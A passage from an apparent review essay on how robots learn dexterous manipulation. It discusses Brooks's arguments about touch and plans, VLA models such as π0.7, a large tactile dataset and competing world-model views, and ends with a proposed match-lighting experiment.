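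Brooks's other, more surprising complaint is that a policy mapping current sensing directly to current action is the wrong thing to learn. People handling objects seem to follow a plan, using touch to adjust how they carry it out. He suggests that the plan might be a finite state machine, and he wants robots to learn both the plan and the adjustments. This moves him closer to Kirsh, who had argued that people can't manage everything by reacting to what is in front of them. It isn't a return to Shakey, though, because a plan of this kind needs no central description of the world, and Brooks had long accepted stored state inside a network.

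The evidence on Brooks's argument about touch is mixed. A colleague he quotes says that folding towels and T-shirts needs a precision of only one to three centimetres, so the towel and laundry results above hardly test the argument. Peeling vegetables, which Ai and colleagues say π0.7 does reliably, is probably a better test. Brooks's criticism of policies fits the earlier VLAs better than systems such as π0.7, which already works through a sequence of steps and receives a short history of images.

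The newsletter topicqueue reports in *5,000 Hours of Touch, and Four Ways to Get It* that NeoteAI and Fudan University have released more than 5,000 hours of robot recordings with touch sensors on every gripper. One model trained on them predicts both future images and future contact. If the model works well, it would answer Brooks's objection to the data and support the case for prediction.

Among researchers who favour world models, Chu and colleagues hold that agents which manipulate objects need predictive models of their environment. Zhu makes the milder claim that good decisions often require an agent to capture, at least implicitly, how its surroundings behave. Zhu adds that a world model can learn from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than robot data. Zhou and colleagues' result on tasks seen only on video is the best support for this among the comparisons described here,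 but it comes from simulation, and video can't supply the forces that Brooks considers essential. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, doubt that larger policies alone will be enough, and think the field mainly lacks ways to turn abundant recordings of behaviour into something robots can learn from.

Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. In March 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and he stood by this in January 2026. He has spent decades building robots, including humanoids, but he also has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors. Lighting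 a match would make a good experiment. Researchers could train one policy on video alone, a second on video and touch, and a third on both with the added task of predicting contact, then compare how often each one lights the match.
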